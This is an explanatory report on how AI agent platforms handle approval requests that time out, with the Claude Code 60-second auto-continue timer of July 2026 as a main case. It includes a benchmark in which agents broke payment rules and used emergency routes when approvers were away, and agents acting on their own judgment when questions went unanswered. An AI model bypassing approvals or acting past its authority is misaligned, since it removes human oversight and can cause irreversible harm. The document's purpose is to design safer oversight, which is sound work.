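Microsoft has planned to raise the general limit at least twice. azurecurve (2023), a blog that tracks Microsoft's release plans, listed runs of more than 30 days for preview in November 2023 and general availability in March 2024, then noted that Microsoft had apparently dropped the feature from the plan. The blog's *New Functionality In Microsoft Power Automate 2024 Wave 2* (2024) listed the feature again a year later, with a preview due in October 2024 and no date for general availability. Microsoft's plan for April to September 2026 doesn't include it, and Microsoft's documentation still gave the 30-day limit in August 2026.

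### Two minutes in a conversation

A much shorter limit applies when an agent calls a flow during a conversation and waits for the result. If the flow takes longer than two minutes to respond, it fails, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio. Microsoft's *Combining Agent Flows with Agents*, an undated post by the Copilot Studio team, puts the limit at 100 seconds and calls the resulting error FlowActionTimedOut. Microsoft also offers an "express mode" that makes flows run faster, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a manager's approval.

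An approval will therefore nearly always exceed this limit. According to the team's post, a flow can't run a multistage approval or a request for information while the agent waits in the chat for the result. The post recommends splitting the flow in two at the step "Respond to the agent". Before that step, the flow does the quick work and returns a short answer, and the agent tells the user that the request has gone to the manager. After that step, the flow sends the approval request and waits, for days if necessary. When the manager answers, the flow starts the agent again and passes it the result. Because this is a new session, the flow must also pass on the original conversation's ID so that the agent can connect the result with the person who asked.

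Microsoft later built a version of this into the product. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft limits async agent flow callbacks by channel* dates the updated guidance to 16 June 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation, a maker can turn on "Asynchronous response" in the settings of "Respond to the agent" so that the flow can run past two minutes and still return its result to the agent. This works only in environments on Microsoft's new infrastructure. But the team's post tells makers to leave the same switch off, because otherwise the flow doesn't appear among the tools that the agent can call and wait for. Makers may need to test which instruction applies to them.

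Microsoft fully supports these callbacks in Teams. They may also work in other channels that Microsoft hasn't formally tested, but they don't work in Microsoft 365 Copilot or over the telephone. An employee who requests a payment through Microsoft 365 Copilot might therefore never get the result there, even if the manager approves the payment and the flow pays the supplier. The maker would have to send the result another way, such as by email.

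Two other behaviors can mislead people about an unanswered request. If the user sends another message while the flow is running, the agent replies without waiting for the flow to finish. In environments that don't support asynchronous responses, the agent may immediately receive "flow completed" while the flow continues in the background. If the agent takes this to mean that the manager agreed, it could tell the employee that the payment was approved before the manager has seen the request.

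### Approvals for single tools

The approval switch for individual tools works differently from an agent flow. The request appears inline, in the channel where people use the agent, and the person can approve the call, approve it for the session, or deny it. The switch was still in development on 1 September 2026, and Microsoft planned general availability for that month.

Microsoft's roadmap entry lists payments as one use of the switch, but doesn't specify a timeout, a default outcome if nobody answers, or whether the agent can do other work while it waits. It's also unclear whether the 30-day limit or the two-minute limit applies. The entry lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as a supported channel, but that doesn't show which limit applies, because Microsoft could handle the new requests separately from the callbacks that fail there.

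The entry also doesn't explain where the request would go if a timer or an incoming file had started the agent and nobody had a chat open. If the finance manager chose "Approve for the session" on Friday morning and the session was still open that evening, the agent could presumably make the $12,000 payment without asking again.

Microsoft has been more explicit about another Copilot Studio feature, human supervision for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. Microsoft's preview documentation says the reviewer receives an email with the date and time the request expires. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the workflow stays paused until then and stops automatically, which is a fail-closed default. Microsoft warns against relying on this supervision as a safeguard because the model determines when a request is sent and may fail to send one. The per-tool switch doesn't depend on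 the model in this way, but Microsoft hasn't published its rule for an unanswered request. Until it does, a company that needs a known deadline for its payments can route them through an agent flow with its own timeout.

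## What happens to the action when the deadline passes

When nobody answers by the deadline, the software can block the action in several ways, which affect the rest of the agent's work differently. Suppose the $12,000 payment is the eighth of 20 in Friday's batch, and the other 19 are small enough to go out without approval. The agent pays in order, so it has made seven payments when it stops to ask the finance manager.

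### Six possible outcomes

| Outcome | The $12,000 payment | The 12 payments after it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Does not go out; the request closes as a refusal | The agent can go on to them | Fail-closed |
| Skip | Does not go out in this run, but may come up again in the next | The agent goes on to them | Fail-closed |
| Cancel the run | Does not go out | Do not go out | Fail-closed |
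| Fail with an error | Does not go out | Do not go out, and the run shows up as a fault | Fail-closed |
| Hold | Stays pending | Wait too, unless the agent can do other work in the meantime | Neither |
| Proceed | Goes out as if the manager had approved it | The agent goes on to them | Fail-open |

Canceling the run stops 12 payments that didn't need approval. Raising an error also stops them. It may trigger a useful alert, or it may trigger an automatic retry, which is dangerous if it pays the first seven suppliers again. Skipping the payment lets the rest of the batch continue but leaves the invoice unpaid, so the agent will probably ask again in its next run. If it runs every hour, the manager will find 63 requests for the same payment on Monday.

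Skipping can also remove a safeguard. If an agent needs approval to check a supplier's bank details and the next step is the payment, skipping the check doesn't stop the payment.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling what agents do, sets rules for actions that the system defers, for example because it lacks the context to decide on them. Any action that needs the result of a deferred one must also wait, so an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way couldn't go out before the payment. If too many deferred actions pile up in one session, the system denies further ones. At the deadline, the system must deny deferred actions by default, and the specification forbids fail-open for them. For actions waiting for a person's approval, it only recommends denial, so an organization can choose fail-open.

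A rejection has different effects in different products. Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions* describes an open-source agent that treats a request as rejected when it reaches its configured timeout. A rejection ends that agent's current turn, so the remaining 12 payments would stop too. In Creatio's gate, the agent receives the refusal and carries on.

### HiveMQ continues after five minutes

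HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, as it stood in August 2026, covers agents that work with industrial equipment and can, for example, adjust an alarm threshold or stop a production line. A new agent carries out every action immediately. If the maker wants approvals, each action runs in one of three "autonomy lanes":

- In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. HiveMQ suggests this for low-risk actions such as logging readings.
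- In the supervised lane, the agent asks and waits, and if nobody responds it applies whichever outcome the maker selected. This is for reversible changes, such as a new threshold.
- In the controlled lane, the agent acts only after a person explicitly approves. This is for high-impact actions such as stopping a line, deleting records or writing to customers.

The maker can choose a lane for the whole agent, for one stage of its work or for a single action, and the most specific choice applies. When a language model does the reasoning, it produces a confidence value between 0 and 1, and an action whose value falls below a lane's threshold moves to a stricter lane.

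What happens after a timeout is a separate setting. "Continue" carries out the action as if a person had approved it, "skip" moves on without it in the current cycle, and "reject" cancels it. To find the outcome, the agent checks these settings in order and uses the first one it finds:

1. the setting for the particular action;
2. the setting for the lane;
3. the setting for the whole agent, which starts out as "continue" after five minutes;
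4. a built-in default, also "continue" after five minutes, which the maker can't change.

This order of settings conflicts with HiveMQ's description of the controlled lane, where an unanswered action is not supposed to run. HiveMQ lists no separate default outcome for that lane, and the agent-wide setting applies to all lanes. Suppose a maker puts payments in the controlled lane and changes nothing else. An unanswered payment should stay unsent according to the lane's description, but the order of settings would send it at 6:05 p.m. HiveMQ's documentation doesn't resolve the conflict, but it advises setting "reject" explicitly for controlled actions, which avoids the problem. Its sample configuration does this, with a ten-minute timeout.

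The conflict is especially worrying for actions that enter the controlled lane because of low confidence. A maker who expected every action to stay in the supervised lane may never have configured the controlled one. If the order of settings prevails, the lowest-confidence actions would run after five minutes without an answer.

HiveMQ's pages are also inconsistent about supervised actions. The July 2026 version of *Respond to a Feedback Request* says that a supervised action runs immediately and that the agent asks for feedback only to learn from it. Yet the same page says that "continue" runs the action after a timeout and is typical for supervised actions, which makes no sense if the action has already run. The August page may reflect a product change or just a correction. A company should test supervised actions on a harmless task before using them for payments.

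A request doesn't block anything if the maker attaches it to the stage in which the agent interprets its data. The cycle continues without waiting for an answer, and the platform stores any answer to adjust later reasoning. Such a request isn't an approval gate, even though its settings include a timeout and a default outcome.

HiveMQ measures timeouts in milliseconds, so a maker who enters 300, meaning seconds, has entered a timeout of 0.3 seconds. If the platform accepts that value and the outcome is "continue", the action will run before anyone can read the request.

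HiveMQ advises makers to match the timeout to how often the agent runs. If an agent runs every two minutes with a ten-minute timeout, about five requests can be open at once. For hours when nobody is on duty, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only during staffed hours, or using a short timeout with "continue" for actions that are acceptable to run without approval. Each request shows the approver the time left and what will happen if nobody answers.

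"Skip" and "reject" both leave the action undone, but only "reject" records a refusal. HiveMQ recommends "reject" where regulations require a recorded human decision, reasoning that the record then covers the decision either way. That reasoning is weak, because a refusal recorded after a timeout isn't a human decision. An auditor would also need the platform's record that the request timed out.

### Agno has a deadline but no timer

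Agno is a programming framework for building agents and workflows. According to the November 2026 version of Agno's *Timeout*, a developer can set a deadline for confirming a step before it runs or for reviewing its output afterwards. If the deadline passes, Agno cancels the workflow by default, but the developer can configure it to skip or approve the step instead. *Timeout* recommends approval for low-risk work where delay is a serious problem, skipping for optional steps, and cancellation where proceeding without review would be unacceptable.

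Agno's cancellation default applies only if the developer sets a deadline, because there is no timeout by default. If the developer requires confirmation and changes nothing else, the action waits until someone answers. Agno doesn't support timeouts when a step pauses for a person to enter data.

Agno has no background timer to enforce a deadline. When the time runs out, nothing happens until the company's own program calls the function continue_run(), which checks the clock and applies the outcome. Suppose the agent asks for the $12,000 payment at 6 p.m. on Friday with a one-hour timeout. The deadline passes at 7 p.m., but the workflow stays paused. If the program next calls the function at 9 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours after the deadline, Agno cancels the workflow at that point, or lets the payment go ahead if the developer chose approval. If the program never calls the function, the request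 stays on hold whichever outcome the developer chose.

The sample code for this feature sets a five-second timeout, waits six seconds and then calls the function, which approves a draft email. According to a comment in the code, the interface or server should make this call in a real application when the timeout expires. Agno supplies the exact expiry time, which a developer can use to display a countdown and schedule the call.

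In July 2026, Agno's documentation still said that if a reviewer didn't respond in time, "the workflow proceeds automatically". Agno has since replaced that wording with an explicit reference to the next call. Anyone who built a workflow from the older wording should check that something makes that call.

Approving a step's output can also let later steps run. In Agno's example, the step under review drafts an email, and the next step, which has no gate of its own, sends it. If the review expires and the default outcome is approval, the workflow goes straight to sending. A developer who wants to control sending should put a confirmation on the sending step.

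### Refusing at once when nobody can answer

Some runs have no way to ask anyone for approval. For example, a developer can start Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from a script with the command "claude -p" or build it into another program through Anthropic's Agent SDK. In version 2.1.302 or later, such a run starts in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. Manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then denies any call that needs approval. The developer can approve certain calls in advance with rules, or supply a program that answers requests as they arrive. Interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have, since version 2.1.283, usually started in auto mode instead, in which a second model reviews actions and the developer no longer gets routine permission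 requests.

Developers can also choose this behavior with the dontAsk mode, in which the session never waits for input. Claude can still do whatever needs no approval, such as reading files in its working folder.

Before version 2.1.302, some scripted runs could start in auto mode too, so actions the same script used to carry out may be blocked after an update. In auto mode, an interactive session goes back to asking the developer after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. A scripted run with no program to answer requests can't go back to asking, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

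Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends refusing the request immediately whenever nobody is watching, because "an approval request for nobody waits forever". A harness is the program around a language model that runs its tools and controls its permissions. Joshi wants the harness to check whether somebody is there for each turn, meaning the work that one message starts. If one message from a person marked the entire chat as watched, a scheduled job that ran in the same chat at 3 a.m. would seem to have an approver. The drawback is that makers have to redesign automated jobs to finish without asking. The recommendation rests mainly on reasoning and on building one harness, and Joshi labels it as believed rather than tested.

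Refusing the $12,000 payment immediately, at 6 p.m. on Friday, would be wrong. The manager is away but can still receive email, and an answer might arrive in the next 63 hours.

### Microsoft's toolkit and older approval systems

*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2 April 2026) announced Microsoft's open-source toolkit for controlling agents while they run. In Microsoft's tutorial *Approval Workflows*, a finance agent asks to transfer $5,000, and the toolkit denies the request if nobody responds within 300 seconds. A developer can choose to allow the action instead, but Microsoft calls this rare, because an action unimportant enough to allow without an answer wouldn't need a person's review.

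A safe timeout protects only against actions that are sent for approval. The tutorial's policy sends transfers and emails to a reviewer, but it allows any tool that no rule mentions. If someone added a second payment tool under a new name and forgot to write a rule for it, the agent could use it without approval.

Software teams used approval gates long before they had AI agents, usually to keep a new version from customers until someone had checked it. In CodePipeline, AWS's service for releasing software, an approval request that gets no response within seven days is by default marked as failed and the release stops, just as it would after a rejection, according to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*. Customers can set the wait for each approval to anything from five minutes to 60 days. On GitHub, a job that needs a reviewer's approval fails if it doesn't get it within 30 days.

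CircleCI, another service for building and releasing software, leaves a job on hold even after the 90-day limit for approving it has passed, according to its *Time-Limit for Approval/Hold Job*. Customers then have to ask support staff to cancel it. Files that an earlier job saved for later ones expire after 15 days, so jobs that need those files would fail if someone approved the hold on day 20, even though CircleCI would still accept the approval.

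Microsoft Entra, which manages people's access to an organization's systems, offers a wider choice of outcomes. In its access reviews, reviewers decide whether people still need the access they have. If reviewers don't respond, the administrator can have the system leave the access unchanged, remove it, approve it or follow the system's recommendation. Leaving it unchanged is fail-open, because people keep access that nobody has confirmed they need, whereas doing nothing about a payment leaves the money in the account. Even if the administrator chooses "remove access", people keep their access until someone applies the results by hand, unless automatic application is on.

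| Product | Wait | Default if nobody answers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ agents with approvals | 5 minutes | Continue; the controlled lane's description conflicts with this | The agent's maker, for an action, a lane or the whole agent |
| Agno | No limit | Hold; cancels the workflow if the developer has set a deadline, once the program next calls it | The developer, for each step |
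| Anthropic's Claude Code, run from a script | None | Deny immediately | The developer, through rules, an answering program or another mode |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, as in the tutorial | 5 minutes | Deny | The developer |
| Gradion AI's agent | As configured | Reject and end the turn | The developer can set the wait |
| Power Automate | 30 days | The run fails unless the maker catches the timeout | The flow's maker, within the platform's limit |
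| AWS CodePipeline | 7 days | Fail | The pipeline's owner can set the wait |
| GitHub deployment reviews | 30 days | Fail | GitHub sets the limit |
| CircleCI approval jobs | 90 days | Hold, but nobody can approve any longer | CircleCI sets the limit |
| Microsoft Entra access reviews | The review period | Whatever the administrator selected | The administrator |

The release systems allow days or weeks, whereas HiveMQ and Microsoft's tutorial allow five minutes. Five minutes is enough for an operator at a screen, but a manager in a meeting would miss the deadline. HiveMQ is the only product in the table whose documented fallback carries out an unanswered action without the maker choosing that outcome.

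### Code that mistakes silence for consent

One wrong test in the code can cause a company to pay when nobody answers, even if it intended the approval gate to be fail-closed. Sample code for DBOS, a programming library for workflows that survive restarts, waits a limited time for a person's response and marks the result as optional, meaning that it may be empty. That empty value is a third possible result, besides approval and rejection, and the next line of the program determines whether the payment is made.

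A programmer might ask either "is the result approved?" or "is the result anything other than rejected?" The two tests give the same answer as long as somebody replies:

| Result of the wait | Pay if approved | Pay unless rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Pays | Pays |
| Rejected | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Empty, because time ran out | Doesn't pay | **Pays** |
| An unrecognized value | Doesn't pay | **Pays** |

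The wrong version passes if a developer tests it only with a yes and a no. The same error can occur in products where makers build flows on screen. According to SPGuides, a Power Automate approval that times out returns the status "TimedOut", which the maker can handle with a condition. If the maker lets the flow continue after a timeout and the condition checks only that the outcome isn't "Reject", the payment goes out.

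Checking only that a reply exists is also wrong, because in Python, the language of the DBOS sample, an ordinary reply object counts as true even if it contains a refusal. The program must check both that it received a reply and that the reply is an approval. Similarly, a database field called "rejected" that starts as false makes every new request look acceptable, so it is safer to use a field called "approved" that starts as false and blocks the action until someone approves it.

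*Faramesh* forwards an action only when its evaluation returns PERMIT, and a deferred action stays suspended. El Bruno's blog post *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) presents a sample for Microsoft's Agent Framework that also requires explicit approval. In the sample, an agent asks to buy ten shares in a simulated trade, and only "y" or "yes" approves it. If the user types "maybe" or nothing, the program asks again, up to five times with five seconds for each attempt, and then denies the request. It also denies the request if the keyboard input fails.

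A correct approval test can become wrong when a product adds a new possible result. *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, a guide from the security vendor Arcjet, gives sample code that sends a refund to a reviewer if the check returns DENY and otherwise lets it through. This works because the sample's check returns only ALLOW or DENY, and an earlier line stops the program if the check is unavailable. But Arcjet's customers can also publish policies that return a third result, Hold. A developer who adopts such a policy should rewrite the test to require ALLOW, so that the code doesn't depend on how a held action is reported.

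### What to tell the agent

To decide sensibly whether to ask again or drop the action, an agent must be able to tell an expired request from a refusal. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for a workaround. Joshi's harness therefore tells the model whether a person or a rule refused the action or there was nobody to ask, and states that the action did not happen. If a person quits the program while a request is open, the request expires, and the harness tells the model that nobody refused it. Joshi leaves open whether models still retry after such messages, so the harness still has to block the action.

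Microsoft's toolkit has separate states for DENY and TIMEOUT, but the tutorial prints DENY as the final decision in both cases. An agent that received only that decision would be unable to tell a refusal from a timeout. El Bruno's sample keeps the distinction in its message, which records whether the user denied the request or the program denied it after five unanswered or invalid attempts. After either kind of denial, the program automatically denies every later request until the user enters a new prompt. This prevents the agent from repeatedly asking the user for approval, but someone who was away for 25 seconds has to start again.

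*Right to History* (2026), a design for keeping verifiable records of what agents do, treats a timeout as a rejection. The agent reserves part of a budget before it acts and loses 20 percent of the reserved amount if its request is rejected. An agent that had reserved 100 units would therefore lose 20 if its approver was on vacation and didn't answer. A company that used these losses to judge which agents make poor requests would penalize the ones whose approvers were slow.

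HiveMQ lets the agent learn from the difference between a response and a timeout. At the end of a cycle, the agent receives the person's choice, any note, and whether the request timed out. In HiveMQ's example, the agent could learn that its requests went out when no operator was available. An agent that knew only that its requests had failed might conclude that people disliked its proposals, when the problem was when the requests were sent.

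The person who asked for the work also needs to know the status of the approval request. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent receives an ID for the pending approval and an estimated wait, which it can pass on to the user. Arcjet recommends giving the user a reference number, because a workflow that stops without explanation looks like a bug. Once the request expires, the agent should tell the user that it is no longer pending. Otherwise, an employee who asked for a payment, for example, may think the manager is still considering it.

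Clear messages may not be enough to prevent workarounds. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that needed two signatures but had only one. The approvers were away throughout, and the agents had no way to contact them. The agents broke the rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user had stated it in the instructions, and in 32.2 percent when it was in an internal document. With added pressure to keep working until the task was done, these rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent.

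In 87 of 98 sampled runs where agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, the agents had written the rule down beforehand. In a larger sample of violations, agents most often broke rules by using an emergency option after the normal route was blocked. Under pressure, the rate at which agents broke document rules ranged from 1 percent to almost 90 percent, depending on the model.

Lee and colleagues didn't test messages about expired requests, but these usually reach an agent as tool results rather than user instructions. Their results suggest that the agent's original instructions should also say that if nobody answers, the agent should leave the payment unsent, report that it is waiting, and not try another route. The payment system should also require approval on its emergency route, since some models will try it anyway.

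## The 60-second automatic continuation in Claude Code, July 2026

For about two days in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default sent its model an instruction to continue if a developer left a question unanswered for 60 seconds. Claude Code is a coding agent that companies use, but it isn't a workflow platform like Power Automate, and its questions normally go to whoever started the work.

### What changed on 1 July

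When the model needs a decision in the middle of a task, such as which database to use for a new project, it can show the developer a multiple-choice question through a tool called AskUserQuestion. These questions used to wait for an answer. Version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, added a timer, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (AFK means "away from keyboard"). After 60 seconds without a response, the tool sent the model a message saying that the user might be away, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 seconds the question looked as if it would wait for an answer.

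The headline is misleading, because the timer didn't approve anything that needed permission:

| What the developer left unanswered | What happened after 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| A multiple-choice question | The agent continued on its own judgment |
| A set of questions, some already answered | The timer submitted those answers and the agent guessed the rest |
| A request for permission to use a tool | It kept waiting |
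| A plan that needed approval | It kept waiting |

nocode.tech is an opinion site that favors no-code platforms, and its account retells an analysis that the developer Olaf Alders published on 17 July. In the Hacker News discussion of that analysis, its author said that Claude had done the research, in sections labeled as such. The finer details of the timer therefore rest on one AI-assisted reading of the program's code, although Anthropic's release notes and the developer who made the change confirm that questions continued automatically by default.

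### How a question became a gate

Many teams approve some of Claude Code's commands in advance, or run it with an option that skips all permission prompts, because an agent that stops before every command isn't much use for automation.

Suppose a developer at the company with the payments agent has already allowed the command that deploys new software, and asks Claude Code to release an update to the payment system. The agent asks whether to deploy to staging, a copy for testing, or to production, which handles real money. The developer has gone to get coffee. After 60 seconds without an answer, the agent chooses production, and the command runs without a permission prompt because the developer had allowed it. The permission system has worked as configured, but nobody decided to change the live system, and the agent's question was the only point at which a person could have stopped the deployment.

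Some users had deliberately relied on questions in this way. One person in the Hacker News discussion had built "human blockers" into automated work, and another pointed out that Superpowers, a popular add-on for Claude Code, begins by asking a series of questions about what the software should do. When developers build Claude into another program, Anthropic's tools send both permission requests and clarifying questions through the same function, which pauses the work until the program returns a response.

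A question is still a poor substitute for an approval gate because the model decides whether to ask, as with Copilot Studio's human supervision. If the model had been confident that the developer meant production, it might have deployed without asking, even with no timer. One commenter defended the feature on these grounds, arguing that limits on an agent should come from outside it. That is good advice for anyone setting up an agent, and here it would mean requiring permission for the deployment command. But it doesn't justify removing the weaker protection without telling the people who depended on it.

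### The complaint and the reversal

On 2 July, Aleksey Nogin reported the behavior as issue 73125 on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for Claude Code. nocode.tech counted 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments on the issue. Within an hour of the report, a commenter found that users could control the timer with CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS, an environment variable (a value set outside the program that changes how it runs). Anthropic hadn't documented the variable, and the program's settings menu had no option for the timer.

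The changelog, Anthropic's list of changes in each version, didn't mention the timer either. The timer was missing from the 30 entries for 2.1.198 and the 24 for 2.1.199, even though the GitHub issue was already open when 2.1.199 came out. Earlier changelogs had mentioned AskUserQuestion 15 times across 13 versions, so Anthropic didn't normally consider the tool too minor to list.

Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, released at 3:51 a.m. UTC on 3 July according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026). nocode.tech puts the reversal about two days after the report, but if the issue's date is also in UTC, it came less than 28 hours after. Anthropic wrote in the release notes that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users could opt into a timeout.

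Only people who updated Claude Code got the reversal. The blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), dated 9 July, describes Claude Code answering its own questions three times that day. The blogger doesn't give the version, but 2.1.198 or 2.1.199 would explain the behavior. The post recommends setting the timeout to "never", which was already the default in 2.1.200, so updating should have been enough.

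Thariq Shihipar, the Claude Code team member who made both the question tool and the change, apologized on Hacker News. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and the timer had received good feedback inside Anthropic. Shihipar agreed that the timer should have been optional from the start and listed in the changelog. He added that the question tool was never really meant as a safety gate but had "evolved in that direction for some users".

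Several commenters objected to one developer taking the blame. They asked why nobody reviewing the release had noticed that the changelog omitted a change in default behavior. One suggested separate stable and beta versions, so that people who rely on the tool at work wouldn't be the first to try a feature like this.

### Stalled jobs and hurried answers

The timer was meant to solve a real problem, as even the critical analysis acknowledges. Its author had left Claude Code on jobs meant to run for hours and found that it had stopped near the start to ask a question. Others run several agents at once and can't watch them all. One commenter thought continuing was the right default, since current models choose well enough and a person can correct the result afterwards.

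That argument supports having a timeout, but not necessarily one as short as 60 seconds. Suppose an agent running an overnight job asks a question at 11:05 p.m. and nobody sees it until 7 a.m. Without a timer, the job loses 475 minutes. A 60-second timer reduces the loss to one minute and a ten-minute timer reduces it to ten, so the longer timer still saves 98 percent of the lost time. It also gives someone at the desk ten times as long to answer. The difference in delay grows if the agent asks often, since twenty unanswered questions would delay the job by 200 minutes with the longer timer and 20 with the shorter.

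Sixty seconds was often too short for people who were at their desks. One commenter looked up the answer in documentation on a second screen and turned back to find that the agent had moved on. The timer ran the same way for this person as for someone who had gone to bed. The countdown also appeared late, which made the problem worse because people didn't know they had to hurry.

Anthropic's good internal feedback may also have been a poor guide to how customers would react. A commenter who had been surprised by the timer suggested that people outside the company are less likely to be equipped for long unsupervised runs. A wrong guess does little harm if the user has already isolated the agent from anything important.

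How easily a person can correct a wrong guess depends on what the agent did. One commenter worried that the agent might overwrite work the developer hadn't saved to version history. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now takes a snapshot of files before each edit by default, so a developer can often restore them, but a snapshot can't undo a deployment or recall an email. Even a commenter who liked the timer wanted the agent to wait indefinitely before deleting anything or changing an outside system. Another said the tool's questions cover authorization, missing information and preferences, which shouldn't share one timeout rule.

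The 384 reactions are good evidence that the default was unpopular with people who follow Claude Code's bug reports. They don't measure how many questions expired, how often the agent chose something the user would have rejected, or how much damage followed. Users who liked the timer, or never noticed it, had little reason to visit the issue.

### The setting since July

The timeout is now a setting called askUserQuestionTimeout, with the values "60s", "5m", "10m" and "never". The default is "never", according to Anthropic's settings reference as of 28 November 2026. If the developer chooses one of the other values, the timer submits whatever options the developer had already selected, or no selection if there were none. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) notes that the timer doesn't fall back on the option the model marked "Recommended".

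The developer might have selected "production" while still thinking and then been called away, so a selected option isn't necessarily a final answer. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, recommends the setting for unattended work but warns that the agent may proceed with a choice the user didn't intend. Tsukuboshi suggests a longer timeout, such as ten minutes, for long automated jobs and "never" where important decisions are likely.

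When Tsukuboshi wrote on 5 July, only individual users could change the setting. An organization can now set it for all its users through managed settings, so a company that wants every question to wait can enforce "never". A project's own settings file can't change the timeout, so developers don't pick up a timer when they download someone else's code.

The undocumented variable, CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS, is a possible loophole. nocode.tech reported in July that it still overrode the new setting. Anthropic's list of environment variables didn't include it in late November, so it is unclear whether it still works. Some of the timer's code evidently survived into the autumn, because on 9 November Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code to reject certain answers from programs that run it if they set a similar undocumented field, afkTimeoutMs.

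On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting for permission prompts, denyInsteadOfPrompting, that also keeps unattended work moving. It automatically refuses permission requests in terminal sessions, as already happens in scripted runs. The agent then continues without the refused action, whereas the July timer let the agent make the developer's decision.

### Similar timers in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also had a 60-second timer on questions that summer. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a post on a vendor's blog, Mercer (2026) traces the timer to autoResolutionMs, an optional field that Codex can attach to a question it asks while planning. The field allows the program displaying the question to resolve it when the time runs out. Mercer suggests instructing Codex to omit the field, or using a small program to remove it before the question appears. Setting a timer on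 each question could let an agent move past a trivial choice while waiting for an important one. But the agent would be judging which of its questions can go unanswered, and it might misjudge the ones it understands least.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had trouble with unpredictable timeouts. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a post on the company's forum, a user reported that the agent received notices that questions had been skipped when the user hadn't skipped them. The delay was usually between 18 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes, but was once only 44 seconds. In one case, the user had typed an answer without submitting it, and the agent received only the skip notice. Asking again was a poor way to recover because each new question removed the previous one from the chat history.

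Cursor's message was worse than Claude Code's in one way, because it described silence as something the user had done, whereas Claude Code's at least told the model that the user might be away.

Cursor's makers removed the timeout. In another forum thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user complained about a build dated 15 June 2026. Someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff replied that recent builds no longer skip questions automatically or discard typed text when time runs out. The agent now waits for as long as the user needs, so a job left running overnight can once again stop at its first question.

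## Whether silence should block the action

An agent that stops at an unanswered request can lose a night's work, and one that carries on can do something nobody is able to reverse. The usual argument for a fail-closed default has three premises:

1. A company puts an approval gate in front of an action because the action needs somebody's consent.
2. Silence isn't consent.
3. A wrong action is often harder to undo than a late one.

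If all three are true of an action, the agent shouldn't carry it out when the deadline passes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for controlling enterprise agents, is consistent with this reasoning. When an approval request expires, the design lets the organization have the agent terminate the operation or hold it, but not proceed with it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits the $12,000 payment. The agent can send the money, but only the finance manager has the authority to approve it. Other gates have weaker reasons. A maker may have added one to watch a new agent during its first weeks, or may have kept a default that requires approval for every outside tool, including tools that only look things up. Blocking a harmless lookup protects nobody, which is a reason to remove the gate rather than let silence open it. If the company keeps the gate,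 the manager will still receive requests that don't matter alongside the ones that do.

The second premise has an exception, because people can agree in advance on what silence will mean. Suppose the manager reads an invoice on Friday afternoon and tells the accounts team to pay it at seven unless they hear otherwise. If they hear nothing, the payment has the manager's consent, which came from the instruction and covers only that invoice. With a fail-open setting, the person who built the agent usually decided what silence would mean, perhaps months earlier, for every payment the agent would ever propose. That person may have had no authority to approve payments.

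The third premise is about consequences, so it can hold for some actions and not others. It holds for *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that checks developers' prompts to coding agents for confidential data. If its classifier doesn't respond within ten seconds, the filter blocks the prompt, because a leak is irreversible and a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences the developer. But the developer can try again immediately, while an agent waiting for a manager's approval may stay blocked all weekend.

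HiveMQ advises makers to judge whether an action is reversible by asking how long it would take to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result first. A payment does badly on both counts because the bank passes the money on, and getting it back may depend on the recipient. A changed setting may do well. The test covers only harm from acting, but a delay can also cause irreversible harm.

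### An approval that works as a veto

Under fail-open, the payment goes out whether the manager approves it or doesn't answer, so only a refusal stops it. Clicking "Approve" just makes the payment go out sooner. The manager therefore has a veto window, even if the screen is labeled as an approval request.

Researchers on automation have long distinguished between a computer that acts only with approval and one that acts unless someone vetoes it. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) gave rise to a widely used scale of ten levels of automation. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer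 acts and then informs the person. A maker who changes the default outcome from "reject" to "continue" moves the agent from level 5 to level 6. If the time limit passes before the manager sees the request on Monday, the result is the same as at level 7.

The numbers don't measure danger, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them. Shneiderman also objects that a single scale implies more automation means less human control, when a good design can have plenty of both. Parasuraman and colleagues had already separated four stages of work: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A payments agent can do the first three without asking anyone and still need approval for the fourth, so a company can save most of the labor without a fail-open default.

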